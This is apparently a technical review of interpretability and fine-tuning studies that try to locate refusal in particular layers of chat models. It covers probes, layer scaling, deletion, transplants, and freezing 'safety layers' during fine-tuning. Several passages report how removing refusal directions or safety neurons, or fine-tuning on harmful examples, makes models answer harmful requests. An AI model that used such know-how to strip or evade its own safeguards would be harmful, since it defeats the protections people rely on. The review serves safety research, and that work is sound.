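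A model may still be able to tell the two sets of questions apart when the average angle shows no gap, as the row for $h = 1$ in the table above illustrates. Zhou and colleagues' probes separated the two sets in base models about as well as in aligned ones, although they may have relied on wording or source there too. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful requests already line up with the refusal direction in base models, which also suggests that alignment builds on something already present in the base model.

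Base models refuse some harmful instructions, contrary to the usual claim that they do not, and their replies show this without a probe. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted replies that opened with a stock refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% of the instructions on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless instructions.

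Kissane and colleagues always chose the highest-scoring next token, so the model's internal computation fully determined each reply. If a base model refuses harmful requests far more often than harmless ones, the two kinds of request must therefore produce different activations before the refusal begins.

The prompt may explain part of the disagreement with Li and colleagues. Kissane and colleagues framed each instruction as a conversation with an assistant, and several readers commented that a model trained to continue text could reasonably predict that an assistant would refuse. Li and colleagues' template mentions an instruction and a response but no assistant, so their base models may have refused less often. Still, Kissane and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2024), who found refusals in the base version of Llama-2-7b, one of the three models in which Li and colleagues saw no gap.

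Other commenters questioned whether these were ordinary base models. Qwen2's developers report using synthetic text from earlier Qwen models and instruction data during pretraining, and the commenters suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data. LLaMA 1 is a better test because its training data predate ChatGPT, and it also refused about half of the harmful requests, though often in short, blunt statements. In another test reported in the comments, Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public text collection, refused 13%. Adding a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant raised this to 100%, but many of these refusals were claims of incompetence.

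Kissane and colleagues also tested whether base and chat models share a refusal mechanism. In the Qwen and Gemma base models, adding a refusal direction taken from either the base or the chat model could induce refusals, and removing the refusal direction nearly eliminated them. In LLaMA 1, adding a direction induced refusals, but removing one did not prevent them. Chat training therefore seems to strengthen an existing mechanism in the newer Qwen and Gemma models. Chat training may have changed more in LLaMA 1, although the model's general weakness could also explain the result.

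The logit lens makes it easier to see what alignment adds. It applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation as if it were the final one and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that the early layers of Llama-2-7b-chat gave meaningless tokens. From about layer 16 to layer 24, normal requests gave words that would begin a willing answer, while harmful ones gave words that would begin a refusal. The base models gave the same formatting words, such as "answer", for both kinds of request.

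They then measured how consistently each of seven aligned models produced the same candidate words for different harmful requests. For each layer, they took the five most common candidates and averaged the share of requests for which each appeared in the top five. Models with higher scores complied less often, with a correlation of −0.516 for plain harmful requests and −0.810 for jailbreaks. With only seven models, the first correlation could easily be due to chance. But the logit lens results, the t-SNE plots and the curves of Li and colleagues all show much more structure after alignment than before. The evidence supports a weaker claim than theirs, which is that alignment greatly enlarges a separation that, at least in some models, already exists after pretraining, and makes refusal follow from it far more reliably.

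### Probes that predict the refusal

Zhou and colleagues trained probes to predict a property of the request. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, trained theirs to predict whether the model would refuse or comply. They were studying why a model is more likely to refuse a harmless request when the user puts an emotional statement before it. They took 512 requests from four benchmarks and set half aside for validation. They ran the other half without the emotional statements and trained a logistic regression on each layer's last-position activations.

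Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Probes scored highest at layer 22 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 25 in Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, as does its predecessor Llama-3-8B, whose safety layers end at layer 12. A middle band of layers could still produce the refusal even though probe accuracy peaks later, because later layers may turn the band's output into something closer to the first word of the reply, from which a probe would predict refusal more easily.

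A direction can also predict refusals without controlling them. Miao and colleagues tested for control by adding their best probe's direction to the activations or subtracting it from them, and comparing the effect with that of a random direction. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each model then refused.

| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.19% | 6.25% |
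| Add the probe's direction | 23.96% | 8.85% |
| Add a random direction | 15.63% | 8.85% |
| Subtract the probe's direction | 6.25% | 8.33% |
| Subtract a random direction | 11.46% | 8.33% |

In Llama, the probe's direction had a clear effect on refusals, though subtracting a random direction also removed some. In Qwen, the direction that best predicted refusal changed the refusal rate by exactly as much as the random direction, and subtracting it raised the rate slightly. It did shift the first token's scores somewhat more than the random direction did. Adding or subtracting more of it might have changed the full replies.

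The choice of layer mattered more in a later experiment, where Miao and colleagues reversed the shift caused by emotional statements, using a group of 32 directions instead of one. Llama refused 21.35% of harmless emotional requests without the correction, 7.29% with it applied at layer 22, 7.81% at a neighbouring layer and 16.15% at the final layer. The differences between layers were larger in Qwen, which refused 22.91% without the correction, 7.29% with it at layer 25, 13.02% at a neighbouring layer and 24.48% at the final layer. These results support their choice of layer over the final one, but the comparison includes no layer from the range that Li and colleagues identified.

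### Where the recognition takes place

Studies that record only the last position also may not show which layer first detects harm. The network processes the tokens of the request at their own positions, and attention can later carry the result to the end of the prompt. If the gap opens at layer 6, that layer may be detecting the harm, or an attention block there may be copying information that layers 0 to 5 had already computed at the word "bomb".

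Li and colleagues offer some evidence against early recognition. Their three-stage account draws on attention scores from Llama-2-7b-chat and Phi-3-mini. These scores favoured function words before the safety layers and, after them, phrases that carry the meaning. The similarity between normal requests also varied much more from pair to pair after the safety layers, which they took as a sign that detailed processing of meaning happens there.

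Neither observation settles the question. The position of a word like "the" can hold information that attention has gathered from earlier tokens, so a layer that attends to "the" may be receiving more than grammatical information. The similarity between normal requests is again an overall measure, which would miss small differences in meaning at earlier layers. Recording activations at every position would show where the information first appears. To find out whether refusal depends on a particular layer, researchers have to change that layer and observe the reply.

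## Scaling, removing or exchanging whole layers

Researchers have tested the role of whole layers by scaling their weights, deleting them, or exchanging them with the corresponding layers of another model. Li and colleagues found their published bands of layers by scaling weights. Groups that deleted or exchanged layers in similar models have often identified different layers.

### Why Li and colleagues counted over-refusals

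Amplifying the layers that recognise harm should make a model more cautious. When Li and colleagues multiplied the weights of layers 7 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2, the number of harmful requests the model answered fell from 29 to 9. Including layer 6 also gave 9, but the model was already refusing nearly everything, so the count could not show whether layer 6 was one of the harm-recognising layers.

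Li and colleagues therefore counted over-refusals on their 721 harmless questions instead. This assumes that the layers that make a model refuse "How to kill the process" also make it refuse harmful requests. They justify the assumption by describing over-refusal as a misclassification that stronger alignment produces. Zhang and colleagues' finding that their probes could not tell over-refusal prompts from harmful ones gives it some support. But amplifying a layer could also raise over-refusal by making the model react more strongly to alarming words, without improving its recognition of harm.

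### Moving the edges of the band

Li and colleagues start their search from the range of layers in which the gap between harmful and normal requests grows. They multiply the weights of every layer in this range by the same factor and count the over-refusals. They then add or drop layers at the upper edge, counting again each time, and fix the edge where the count peaks. They set the lower edge the same way. With a factor below 1, which weakens the layers, they look for the lowest count instead.

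For Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses 169 of the questions when unaltered, they used a factor of 1.15:

| Layers scaled, moving the upper edge | Refusals | Layers scaled, moving the lower edge | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 187 | 8–14 | 263 |
| 9–13 | 227 | 7–14 | 268 |
| 9–14 | 237 | 6–14 | 297 |
| 9–15 | 218 | 5–14 | 189 |
| 9–16 | 219 | 4–14 | 202 |

Adding layer 14 raises the count from 227 to 237, but adding layer 15 lowers it to 218, so layer 14 becomes the upper edge. Extending the range down to layer 6 then raises the count to 297, but adding layer 5 lowers it to 189, so the band is layers 6 to 14.

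Li and colleagues ran the search on Phi-3-mini twice, once weakening the layers and once strengthening them. The unaltered model refuses 270 of the questions.

| Layers scaled in Phi-3-mini | Refusals, factor 0.8 | Refusals, factor 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | 209 | 292 |
| 11–14 | 190 | 329 |
| 11–15 | 149 | 368 |
| 11–16 | 181 | 311 |
| 11–17 | 189 | 299 |
| 13–15 | 237 | 279 |
| 12–15 | 182 | 293 |
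| 10–15 | 177 | 350 |
| 9–15 | 163 | 330 |

Both searches end at layers 11 to 15. The result at 0.8 is a little less tidy, because the count starts to fall again when the range reaches layer 9. The final bands cover between a sixth and a third of each network:

| Model | Factor | Safety layers | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.2 | 6–12 | 7 of 32 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 1.15 | 6–14 | 9 of 32 |
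| gemma-2b-it | 1.1 | 6–11 | 6 of 18 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 0.8 and 1.2 | 11–15 | 5 of 32 |

The last layer of the Llama-3 band, layer 12, is also the one from which Arditi and colleagues took that model's refusal direction.

### How firmly the counts fix the band

A 32-layer model has 528 possible ranges of adjacent layers, and the published search for Llama-2-7b-chat covers ten of them, all close to the initial guess. Li and colleagues chose the upper edge while the lower edge was at layer 9, and they don't report rechecking it after moving the lower edge to layer 6. Because the search moves one edge at a time, it can stop at a range that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The counts also include no range entirely outside the band, such as layers 20 to 28, so they can't show that amplifying those layers would have less effect.

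In Llama-2, amplifying layers 6 to 14 adds 128 refusals to the baseline of 169, but including layer 5 removes 108 of the added refusals. This drop is too large to be the dilution that Li and colleagues expect from an irrelevant layer. In the earlier toy calculation, dilution lowered the refusal share only from 0.647 to 0.640, whereas here adding one layer to nine cancels 84% of the effect. Amplifying layer 5 may distort information that the later layers need, or its output may oppose the refusal signal. Either way, layer 5 strongly affects refusal, although it lies outside the band.

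Multiplying a layer's weights also changes its output by more than the factor suggests. An attention block passes information through two matrices in succession, so multiplying both by 1.15 raises the block's output by a factor of 1.15² ≈ 1.32, even if it attends to the same tokens. The matrices that set the attention scores grow too, which concentrates attention on the tokens that already scored highest. The feed-forward blocks of these models combine three matrices, so their output grows by a factor of roughly 1.15³ ≈ 1.52. Scaling therefore changes what a layer computes as well as the size of its output, and a resulting change in refusals may not come from a stronger version of the layer's normal output.

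The way Li and colleagues chose the scaling factor raises another doubt. They moved away from 1 in steps of 0.05 until the standard deviation of the counts reached about 15 to 20. At a factor of 1.05, the counts for Llama-2 ranges starting at layer 9 and ending at layers 13, 14, 15 and 16 were 185, 184, 183 and 187. The highest count is for the range ending at layer 16 instead of layer 14, though differences of one to four questions could easily be chance. Choosing a factor for the spread it produces makes a visible peak more likely but does not determine where the peak falls. The agreement between the two Phi-3 searches is more persuasive, because this selection method would not make factors of 0.8 and 1.2 lead to the same five layers. Li and colleagues report searches with factors both below and above 1 only for Phi-3.

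In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat the search on the same four models. They followed the original implementation but could not reproduce the published results, and they list the band as unidentifiable in every model. They report 731 questions for the counting stage and the original reports 721, so the two sets may have differed. The failure weakens confidence in the band's exact edges more than in the overall finding, since Zhang and colleagues did reproduce the mid-network gap where the search starts.

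Li, Su and colleagues also propose that a real safety region should stay the same whichever harmful prompts researchers use to find it, a requirement that Li and colleagues did not test. They ran three methods, which pick out single weights, neurons, or parts of a fine-tuning update, on ten sets of prompts each. For each method, they divided the number of components it selected every time by the number it selected at least once, so a score of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Most scores lay between 0.28 and 0.72, and they fell further after the group excluded components that also mattered for ordinary requests. For the neuron method on Llama-2-7b-chat, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.16. The test is demanding because a component must appear in all ten selections to count, but the results give some reason to expect that a different set of over-refusal questions would shift the edges of a band.

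### Deleting layers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, also use the term "safety layers", but they found theirs by removing layers. They cut one or more consecutive layers, up to half of the network, and gave the shortened model an unmodified harmful request. They recorded the removed layers as candidates if the reply turned harmful, and stopped if it turned into nonsense. They repeated this for many requests and ranked the layers by how often they were candidates.

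In all four models tested, almost all the layers identified were early ones. The defence based on this result uses layers 4, 5 and 6 in Llama-2-7B and layers 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B. Requiring a harmful reply is a useful check, because a model that had lost its general abilities could not produce one.

Li and colleagues say that Zhao and colleagues' ranges, for example in Llama-2-7b-chat, "differ entirely" from their own. The three layers used in the defence do overlap with the band of layers 6 to 14, but only at layer 6, one of the eleven layers the two sets cover together.

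The ranking may exaggerate the difference. Suppose that layer 6 is the only layer whose removal leads to harmful replies. A researcher starts at each of layers 1 to 6 in turn and deletes layers upwards until the reply becomes harmful. The deleted ranges are then 1–6, 2–6 and so on, down to layer 6 alone. Layer 6 appears six times, layer 5 five times and layer 4 four times, although removing layers 4 and 5 does not make replies harmful. The top three are layers 4, 5 and 6, as in Zhao and colleagues' selection for Llama-2, and the top five are layers 2 to 6, as in their selection for Mistral. Real models are unlikely to be this simple, but the example shows that layers just below an important one can rank highly without contributing to safety themselves.

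Other interventions also point to the first half of the network. *SoK* (2025) reports that harmful requests succeeded 10.8% of the time after researchers altered safety-related neurons in layers 2 to 8, compared with 8.0% for layers 12 to 18 and 0.4% for layers 22 to 28. Altering such neurons in all layers raised the success rate to 46.8%, far more than the three groups' rates combined. Some of the difference may come from the layers that the groups leave out, but it also suggests that intact layers can maintain refusal when only part of the network is damaged.

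*Panacea* (2025) surveys earlier studies of Llama-2-7B and concludes that most of them associate safety with early and middle layers, but the studies agree only loosely on which ones. It places the divergence that Li and colleagues observed at around layers 10 to 20, whereas Li and colleagues' own band for this model ends at layer 14. It also cites a near-complete breakdown of safety after researchers disabled the first ten layers, which include all the layers that Zhao and colleagues selected but less than half of Li and colleagues' band.

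### Limiting activations at chosen layers

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied where jailbreak prompts take effect. They compared the last-token activations of more than 30,000 benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts in Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer chat model without dedicated safety training. At each layer, the activations of plain harmful requests formed a compact region, and those of jailbreak prompts fell mostly outside it. This shift began in the low layers and was largest in the low and middle layers.

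Their defence pulls unusually large coordinates of an activation back towards the layer's average. An automatic search for where to apply it mainly chose layers 2 and 12 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B. The search favoured solutions that used few layers, so a layer it left out could still be important. A small correction at the chosen layers blocks jailbreaks efficiently, but the model may detect harm at other layers.

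Gao and colleagues also pushed the activations of harmful requests in random directions and measured how far they could push before refusals dropped sharply. This distance grew with depth, and they conclude that the early layers are easier to exploit. But activation vectors usually get longer as layers add to the residual stream, so a push of a given length is a smaller relative change in a late layer. Dividing each distance by the typical activation length at that layer would make the comparison fairer.

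### Moving layers into another model

Transplanting layers from an aligned model into its base model tests whether those layers make the base model refuse. Li and colleagues copied layers 16 to 31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into the base model Llama-3-8B and asked the hybrid 100 harmful questions. It showed no tendency to refuse, but its answers improved. GPT-4o rated them for coherence, detail and relevance on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.88 for the base model to 3.19 for the hybrid. Transplanting the first half of the layers, which contains the safety layers and everything before them, raised the average only to 2.03.

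They take this as support for their three-stage account, in which layers after the band handle meaning. The first result does suggest that the later layers cannot produce refusal without aligned layers before them. The second result omits how many of the 100 questions the hybrid refused after receiving the first half, which is the most important number for the safety layers. We can't infer it from the quality score, because a brief refusal contains little detail and might score no better than a poor answer.

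Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, counted refusals after many such transplants. They copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a partner with identical architecture, tested the hybrid on harmful prompts and inspected every reply by hand. They used two pairs of models. The first was RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the 28-layer reasoning model from which it derives. The second was a safety-trained Llama model and Llama-3.1-8B, both with 32 layers.

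Zong and colleagues took 30 prompts each from TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, choosing ones that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. They later repeated the main tests on the RealSafe pair with 100 new prompts selected in the same way. The table gives the number of refusals for each collection, in the order above.

| Weights copied | RealSafe pair, of 30 | Llama pair, of 30 | RealSafe pair, of 100 |
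|---|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks in all layers | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Feed-forward blocks in all layers | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 | 61 |
| First half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 | 24 |
| Second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 | 44 |
| Five middle layers | 8, 2, 11 | 0, 0, 0 | 8 |

In every comparison, copying the feed-forward blocks restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention blocks. But the feed-forward blocks also hold more weights, about four times as many as the attention blocks in Llama-3.1-8B and about seven times as many in the Qwen architecture of the other pair. Copying equal numbers of weights would show more clearly whether the type of block matters.

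Which half restored more refusals depended on the model pair. In the Llama pair, the second half alone restored almost none, which agrees with Li and colleagues' transplant, and the first half restored up to 18 of 30. In the RealSafe pair, the second half did at least as well as the first on every set and clearly better on the 100 new prompts. The receiving model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, may explain the difference. Its developers had already trained it to reason and answer questions, so it is not strictly a base model, and its own early layers may provide enough information about harm for the transplanted later layers to use.

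Zong and colleagues then divided the feed-forward blocks into groups of four layers and copied one group at a time. Layers 8 to 11 did best overall. In the RealSafe pair, they restored 7 refusals on TwinPrompt, 3 on SGXSTest and 10 on AdvBench. In the Llama pair, they restored 2, 0 and 1 on the same benchmarks. When Zong and colleagues built hybrids by repeatedly adding the most useful group, layers 8 to 11 were added first in all six searches.

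That consistency is weaker than it looks. On SGXSTest, five groups tied at 3 refusals in the RealSafe pair, and all eight groups tied at zero in the Llama pair. Zong and colleagues broke ties by counting replies that were safe without being explicit refusals, so those replies, not refusals, decided two of the six first places. On the 100 new prompts, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 restored 11, a difference that chance could easily produce.

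Some of the smaller counts may also be due to chance. The models generated text with some randomness, so the receiving model could answer a prompt on one run and refuse it on the next. Transplanting the attention blocks or the first, middle or last five layers gave exactly 8 refusals on the 100 prompts in each case. Rerunning the unaltered receiving model on the same prompts would show how many refusals to expect without any transplant.

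The clearest result is that copying the parts together restored more refusals than copying them separately. In the Llama pair, copying the eight groups one at a time restored 3 TwinPrompt refusals in total, while copying them together restored 21. On SGXSTest, copying only the attention blocks restored none and copying only the feed-forward blocks restored 4, although the complete safety-trained model had refused all 30 prompts. Most of these refusals evidently require several aligned parts working together.

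Adding parts can also reduce refusal. In the RealSafe pair, the hybrid with six of the seven groups refused 24 of the 30 harmful TwinPrompt prompts and 9 of the 30 harmless ones. With the last group added, it refused 19 harmful prompts and 11 harmless ones. Choosing the hybrid with the most over-refusal, the measure Li and colleagues used, would therefore have selected all seven groups, although the hybrid with six refused more harmful prompts.

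### Exchanging the full state

Researchers can also exchange a layer's activations without changing its weights. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, removed refusal from six aligned models by fine-tuning them on harmful examples. They then ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's, both for the prompt and for every token of the reply.

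Refusal stayed low when they did this at early layers, then returned abruptly at a certain depth. They define the transition as the first measured layer at which refusal reaches half its maximum. In Llama-3.1-8B, it came at layer 15 in one set of runs and layer 17 in another. As a control, they copied in the activations for an unrelated harmless prompt, and refusal stayed close to zero.

The experiment shows that refusal is recoverable by layer 15, but the transition does not identify a band of layers responsible for it, because the activation at layer 15 contains the work of every earlier layer. The depth of the transition also depends on how badly training damaged the model. In all six models, it was deeper after training on 100 harmful examples than after training on the smallest number that removed refusal, perhaps because more heavily altered later layers need a stronger signal. Lee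 and colleagues caution that finding such a depth does not prove that freezing the layers below it will protect the model.

### Whether these methods measure the same property

Gao and colleagues attribute earlier disagreements about which layers matter to small samples, often of about 100 prompts. But large samples would not make these methods agree, because the methods respond to different properties of a network. For example, in another toy network, case E, layer 3 writes a signal that the request is harmful. Layers 4, 5 and 6 each write 2 along the refusal direction if that signal is present at any strength, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 3. On a harmful request, the intact network reaches 6 and refuses.

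| Experiment on case E | Layers with an effect |
|---|---|
| Delete one layer at a time and look for an answer | 3 |
| Multiply one layer's output by 1.2 and measure the total | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Disable layers 4 to 6, then copy in the intact network's state | Refusal returns from layer 5 onwards |
| Copy one layer at a time into a network that lacks all four functions | None |

Deleting layer 4, 5 or 6 leaves a total of 4, so the model still refuses, but deleting layer 3 leaves a total of 0. Amplifying layer 3 has no effect because the later layers depend only on whether its signal is present. The intact state contains 2 after layer 4 and 4 after layer 5, so refusal returns at layer 5. In the last row, a transplant needs layer 3 and at least two of the other layers. If the receiving network already had the harm signal, two of the later layers would be enough, which may have happened in the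 RealSafe pair.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes safety training confined to 16 of the 48 layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training layers 17 to 32 gave a better balance between safety and reasoning than training layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40. This shows where training can add refusal with little loss of other abilities, but an already aligned model may detect harm in different layers.

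Case E offers one way to reconcile the results for Llama-2. Layers 4 to 6 might supply information about harm, and layers 6 to 14 might turn it into a refusal. Deletion would then identify the early layers as important, scaling would identify the later ones, and disturbing layer 5 could undo the effect of amplifying layers 6 to 14. One test would be to delete layers 4 and 5 and measure how much layers 6 to 14 still add to the refusal direction on harmful requests. If they add almost nothing while the model still answers ordinary questions well, they depend on the earlier layers. If they add as much as before, the two groups of layers contribute to refusal separately.

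## Freezing layers during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights gradually by training it further on new examples. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their four models with the safety layers frozen, so those layers' weights did not change. After training on harmless data, the models still refused most harmful requests. This protection weakened as harmful examples were added to the data, and other groups' tests have found it less reliable.

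### Why harmless data can weaken refusal

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the answers in the new data become more probable. If the data contain no harmful requests, the training objective does not penalise the model for ceasing to refuse them. The same weights process every request, so a change that improves answers about mortgages can also alter the reply to a question about explosives.

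Fine-tuning on answers that open compliantly is particularly damaging to refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that refusal would be harder to undo if fine-tuning preserved the model's probabilities for the first tokens of its reply. Suppose a harmful request gives a refusing opening a score of 5 and a compliant opening a score of 2. If these are the only options, softmax gives the refusal a probability of $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 95%. If fine-tuning then raises the score of the compliant opening by 4 for every request, that probability falls to 27%, even though the model recognises harm as well as before.

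Lee and colleagues found some evidence that recognition of harmful prompts survives. They trained probes on six aligned models and applied them, unchanged, after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had almost eliminated refusal. The probes still scored a random harmful prompt above a random benign one between 75% and 99.5% of the time. Word choice could explain much of this, because a classifier that used only the words in each prompt reached about 84%. The probes' scores had also shifted, so the original cut-off between harmful and benign prompts often no longer worked.

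Freezing a band of middle layers tests whether fine-tuning erodes refusal mainly by changing the weights in those layers. As in the toy model, fine-tuning could still change later layers so that they override the frozen layers' output, or change earlier layers so that the frozen layers receive different input.

### Freezing the safety layers

Li and colleagues' method, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), freezes the safety layers during fine-tuning. To test it, they took harmless instructions and answers from a dataset that mixes finance with general conversation. One training set had 4,000 examples whose answers all began by agreeing to the request, and another had 1,000 ordinary examples. They trained each model for three passes through the data, with and without the safety layers frozen, and measured the harmful rate.

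When the fine-tuning answers opened compliantly, the harmful rate rose by an average of 2.84 percentage points with the safety layers frozen and by 58.03 points with full fine-tuning, which updates every layer. With ordinary data, it rose by 3.51 and 25.53 points, respectively. In a third dataset, only half of the answers opened compliantly, each in response to an instruction containing a trigger phrase, and the rate rose by about 4 and 58 points.

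The effect of freezing layers does not seem to come from the models learning less during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing the models' answers to 500 new instructions with reference answers, using a measure of word overlap called Rouge-L. Models with the band frozen scored about as well as fully fine-tuned ones, and slightly better after training on compliant openings. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also stayed close.

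However, the reference answers came from the original dataset, apparently without the added compliant openings. A model that had not learned these openings could therefore have scored better on Rouge-L. Counting the openings in replies to harmless requests would show whether the models with frozen bands had learned them equally well.

### The control bands

Li and colleagues also froze all the layers before the band, or all the layers after it. The next table gives the harmful rate after training on compliant openings, with the number of frozen layers in brackets.

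| Model | Before training | No layers frozen | Safety layers frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.77% | 42.69% | 6.15% (7) | 65.77% (6) | 33.65% (19) |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 1.35% | 58.85% | 6.73% (9) | 70.96% (6) | 50.58% (17) |
| gemma-2b-it | 3.27% | 54.04% | 6.35% (6) | 57.88% (6) | 44.42% (6) |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.77% | 87.69% | 3.27% (5) | 65.58% (11) | 58.65% (16) |

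In Llama-3, freezing layers 6 to 12 kept the harmful rate at 6.15%, close to its starting value. Freezing layers 0 to 5 resulted in a rate of 65.77%, well above the 42.69% from full fine-tuning. This may be because training has to change the safety layers more when the early layers cannot adapt. Freezing layers 13 to 31 gave partial protection, with a rate of 33.65%.

On this dataset, freezing the later layers prevented 14% to 33% of the rise in harmful rate across the four models, while freezing the safety layers prevented 91% to 99%. With ordinary data, freezing the later layers helped in Llama-3 and Phi-3 but slightly raised the harmful rate in Llama-2 and Gemma.

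Gemma is the only model in which the control bands are the same size as the safety layers, at six layers each. Its harmful rate was 6.35% with the safety layers frozen, compared with 57.88% with the earlier band frozen and 44.42% with the later one. In the other models, the later bands are roughly two to three times as large as the safety layers, but freezing them protects much less. The number of frozen layers therefore cannot explain the advantage of the safety layers.

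These controls support the importance of the middle of the network more strongly than they support the exact edges of the band. Li and colleagues say that freezing only part of the band protects less than freezing all of it, but they give no figures. Freezing nearby bands of the same size, such as layers 4 to 10 or 8 to 14 in Llama-3, would test the edges more directly. Li and colleagues also report only one figure per condition, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

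Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested SPPFT on Llama-2 in *Anchoring Refusal Direction* and found a much smaller benefit. They trained the model on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 everyday dialogues, then measured how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over two sets of plain requests and four jailbreak methods. The success rate was 6.12% before training, 61.18% after unprotected training and 47.42% after training with the safety layers frozen. Freezing also reduced accuracy on the reasoning task from 66.0% to 59.6%.

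Several differences could explain the weaker result. Du and colleagues made ten passes through their data, so the model processed about 55 times as many training examples as in Li and colleagues' test with ordinary data. They also used LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains small additions to them, and applied it only to the attention blocks. Most of their safety tests were jailbreaks, whereas Li and colleagues used plain requests. In Du and colleagues' tests, however, freezing the band gave only partial protection even on plain requests from the AdvBench collection, where the average harm score on the 1-to-5 scale was 1.03 before training, 2.02 after unprotected training and 1.65 after training with the band frozen.

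### Harmful examples in the training data

Li and colleagues next mixed harmful examples into 1,000 normal ones. The table shows the resulting harmful rates for the two models they tested.

| Harmful examples added | Llama-2, no layers frozen | Llama-2, band frozen | Phi-3, no layers frozen | Phi-3, band frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.0% | 7.9% | 59.4% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 53.7% | 25.6% | 90.7% | 23.3% |
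| 200 | 93.5% | 68.3% | 98.8% | 78.8% |

With one harmful example for every five normal ones, Llama-2 answered 68.3% of harmful requests even with the band frozen. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was also 30 times lower for Llama-2 and 60 times lower for Phi-3 than in the tests with harmless data. Larger updates might have weakened the protection even with a smaller share of harmful examples.

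Freezing also helped when Li and colleagues trained the models to prefer harmful replies over refusals. Across the four models, harmful rates after this training were 10.8% to 16.4% with the band frozen and 26.5% to 41.6% without freezing.

Lee and colleagues tested the published safety-layer bands under harsher conditions, training the same four models on 100 harmful examples with no normal data and repeating each run three times. Before training, every model refused more than 92% of harmful requests. After training with the safety layers frozen, no model refused more than 19% in any run. As a control, they froze the same number of layers elsewhere in each network, and the results were too similar to show any advantage for freezing the safety layers.

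They also froze larger parts of six models, from layer 0 up to the depth at which refusal had returned in their activation-copying experiment. In Llama-3.1-8B this meant layers 0 to 17, which include every layer in the band published for Llama-3. Training on 100 harmful examples still reduced refusal from 92–96% to at most 1%.

Freezing these layers did help when there was less harmful training data. Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing after 10 harmful examples but had stopped by 25. After training on a mixed set of 100 examples, it still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests when 5 of the examples were harmful, but only 8% to 14% when 15 were. In tests on four models with little harmful data, freezing the early and middle layers preserved more refusals on average than freezing the same number of layers at the end of the network. The position of the frozen layers therefore affects how much harmful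 data it takes to make a model stop refusing.

Freezing the early and middle layers during training on 100 harmful examples also reduced the share of replies that Llama Guard rated unsafe in all six models. About 30% of replies were rated safe but contained no refusal phrase, so refusal counts omit them, compared with 7% after unrestricted training. Two-thirds of the safe replies in that 30% included a legal or ethical warning. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the share of unsafe replies fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. Freezing an equal number of other layers had almost no such effect.

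SPPFT did worse when Du and colleagues added 100 harmful examples to their training set. Harmful requests then succeeded 76.21% of the time with the band frozen and 67.06% of the time without protection. The difference is modest and comes from one model, but it provides no evidence that freezing the band helped.

### Freezing scattered neurons

Freezing a band of layers also freezes many components that have nothing to do with safety. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) had identified safety-critical neurons scattered across the network. Li and colleagues froze these neurons instead, matching the proportion of parameters in each safety band. After training on compliant openings, Llama-3's harmful rate was 41.92%, compared with 42.69% after full fine-tuning. The other models also showed little or no benefit. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) also reports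 that freezing safety-critical neurons does not generally prevent later fine-tuning attacks.

Li and colleagues suggest that the scattered neurons may contribute more to understanding meaning than to safety. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, got a better result with a different selection method. They scored each unit (a neuron or an input channel) separately on harmful requests with refusals and on ordinary instructions. The score measured how much the unit's activation varied across examples, weighted by the size of its outgoing weights. Units that scored high on the harmful requests but low on the ordinary instructions made up only 1.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.4% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

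Removing these units from models run without a system prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 18% to 84% in Llama-2 and from 29% to 93% in Llama-3. Average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by less than 4 points. Li and Kim also found that fine-tuning Llama-2 on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, shifted more than 65% of its safety units to other roles. They proposed to prevent this by freezing the safety units, along with the 6% of units that mattered most among those serving both safety and ordinary tasks.

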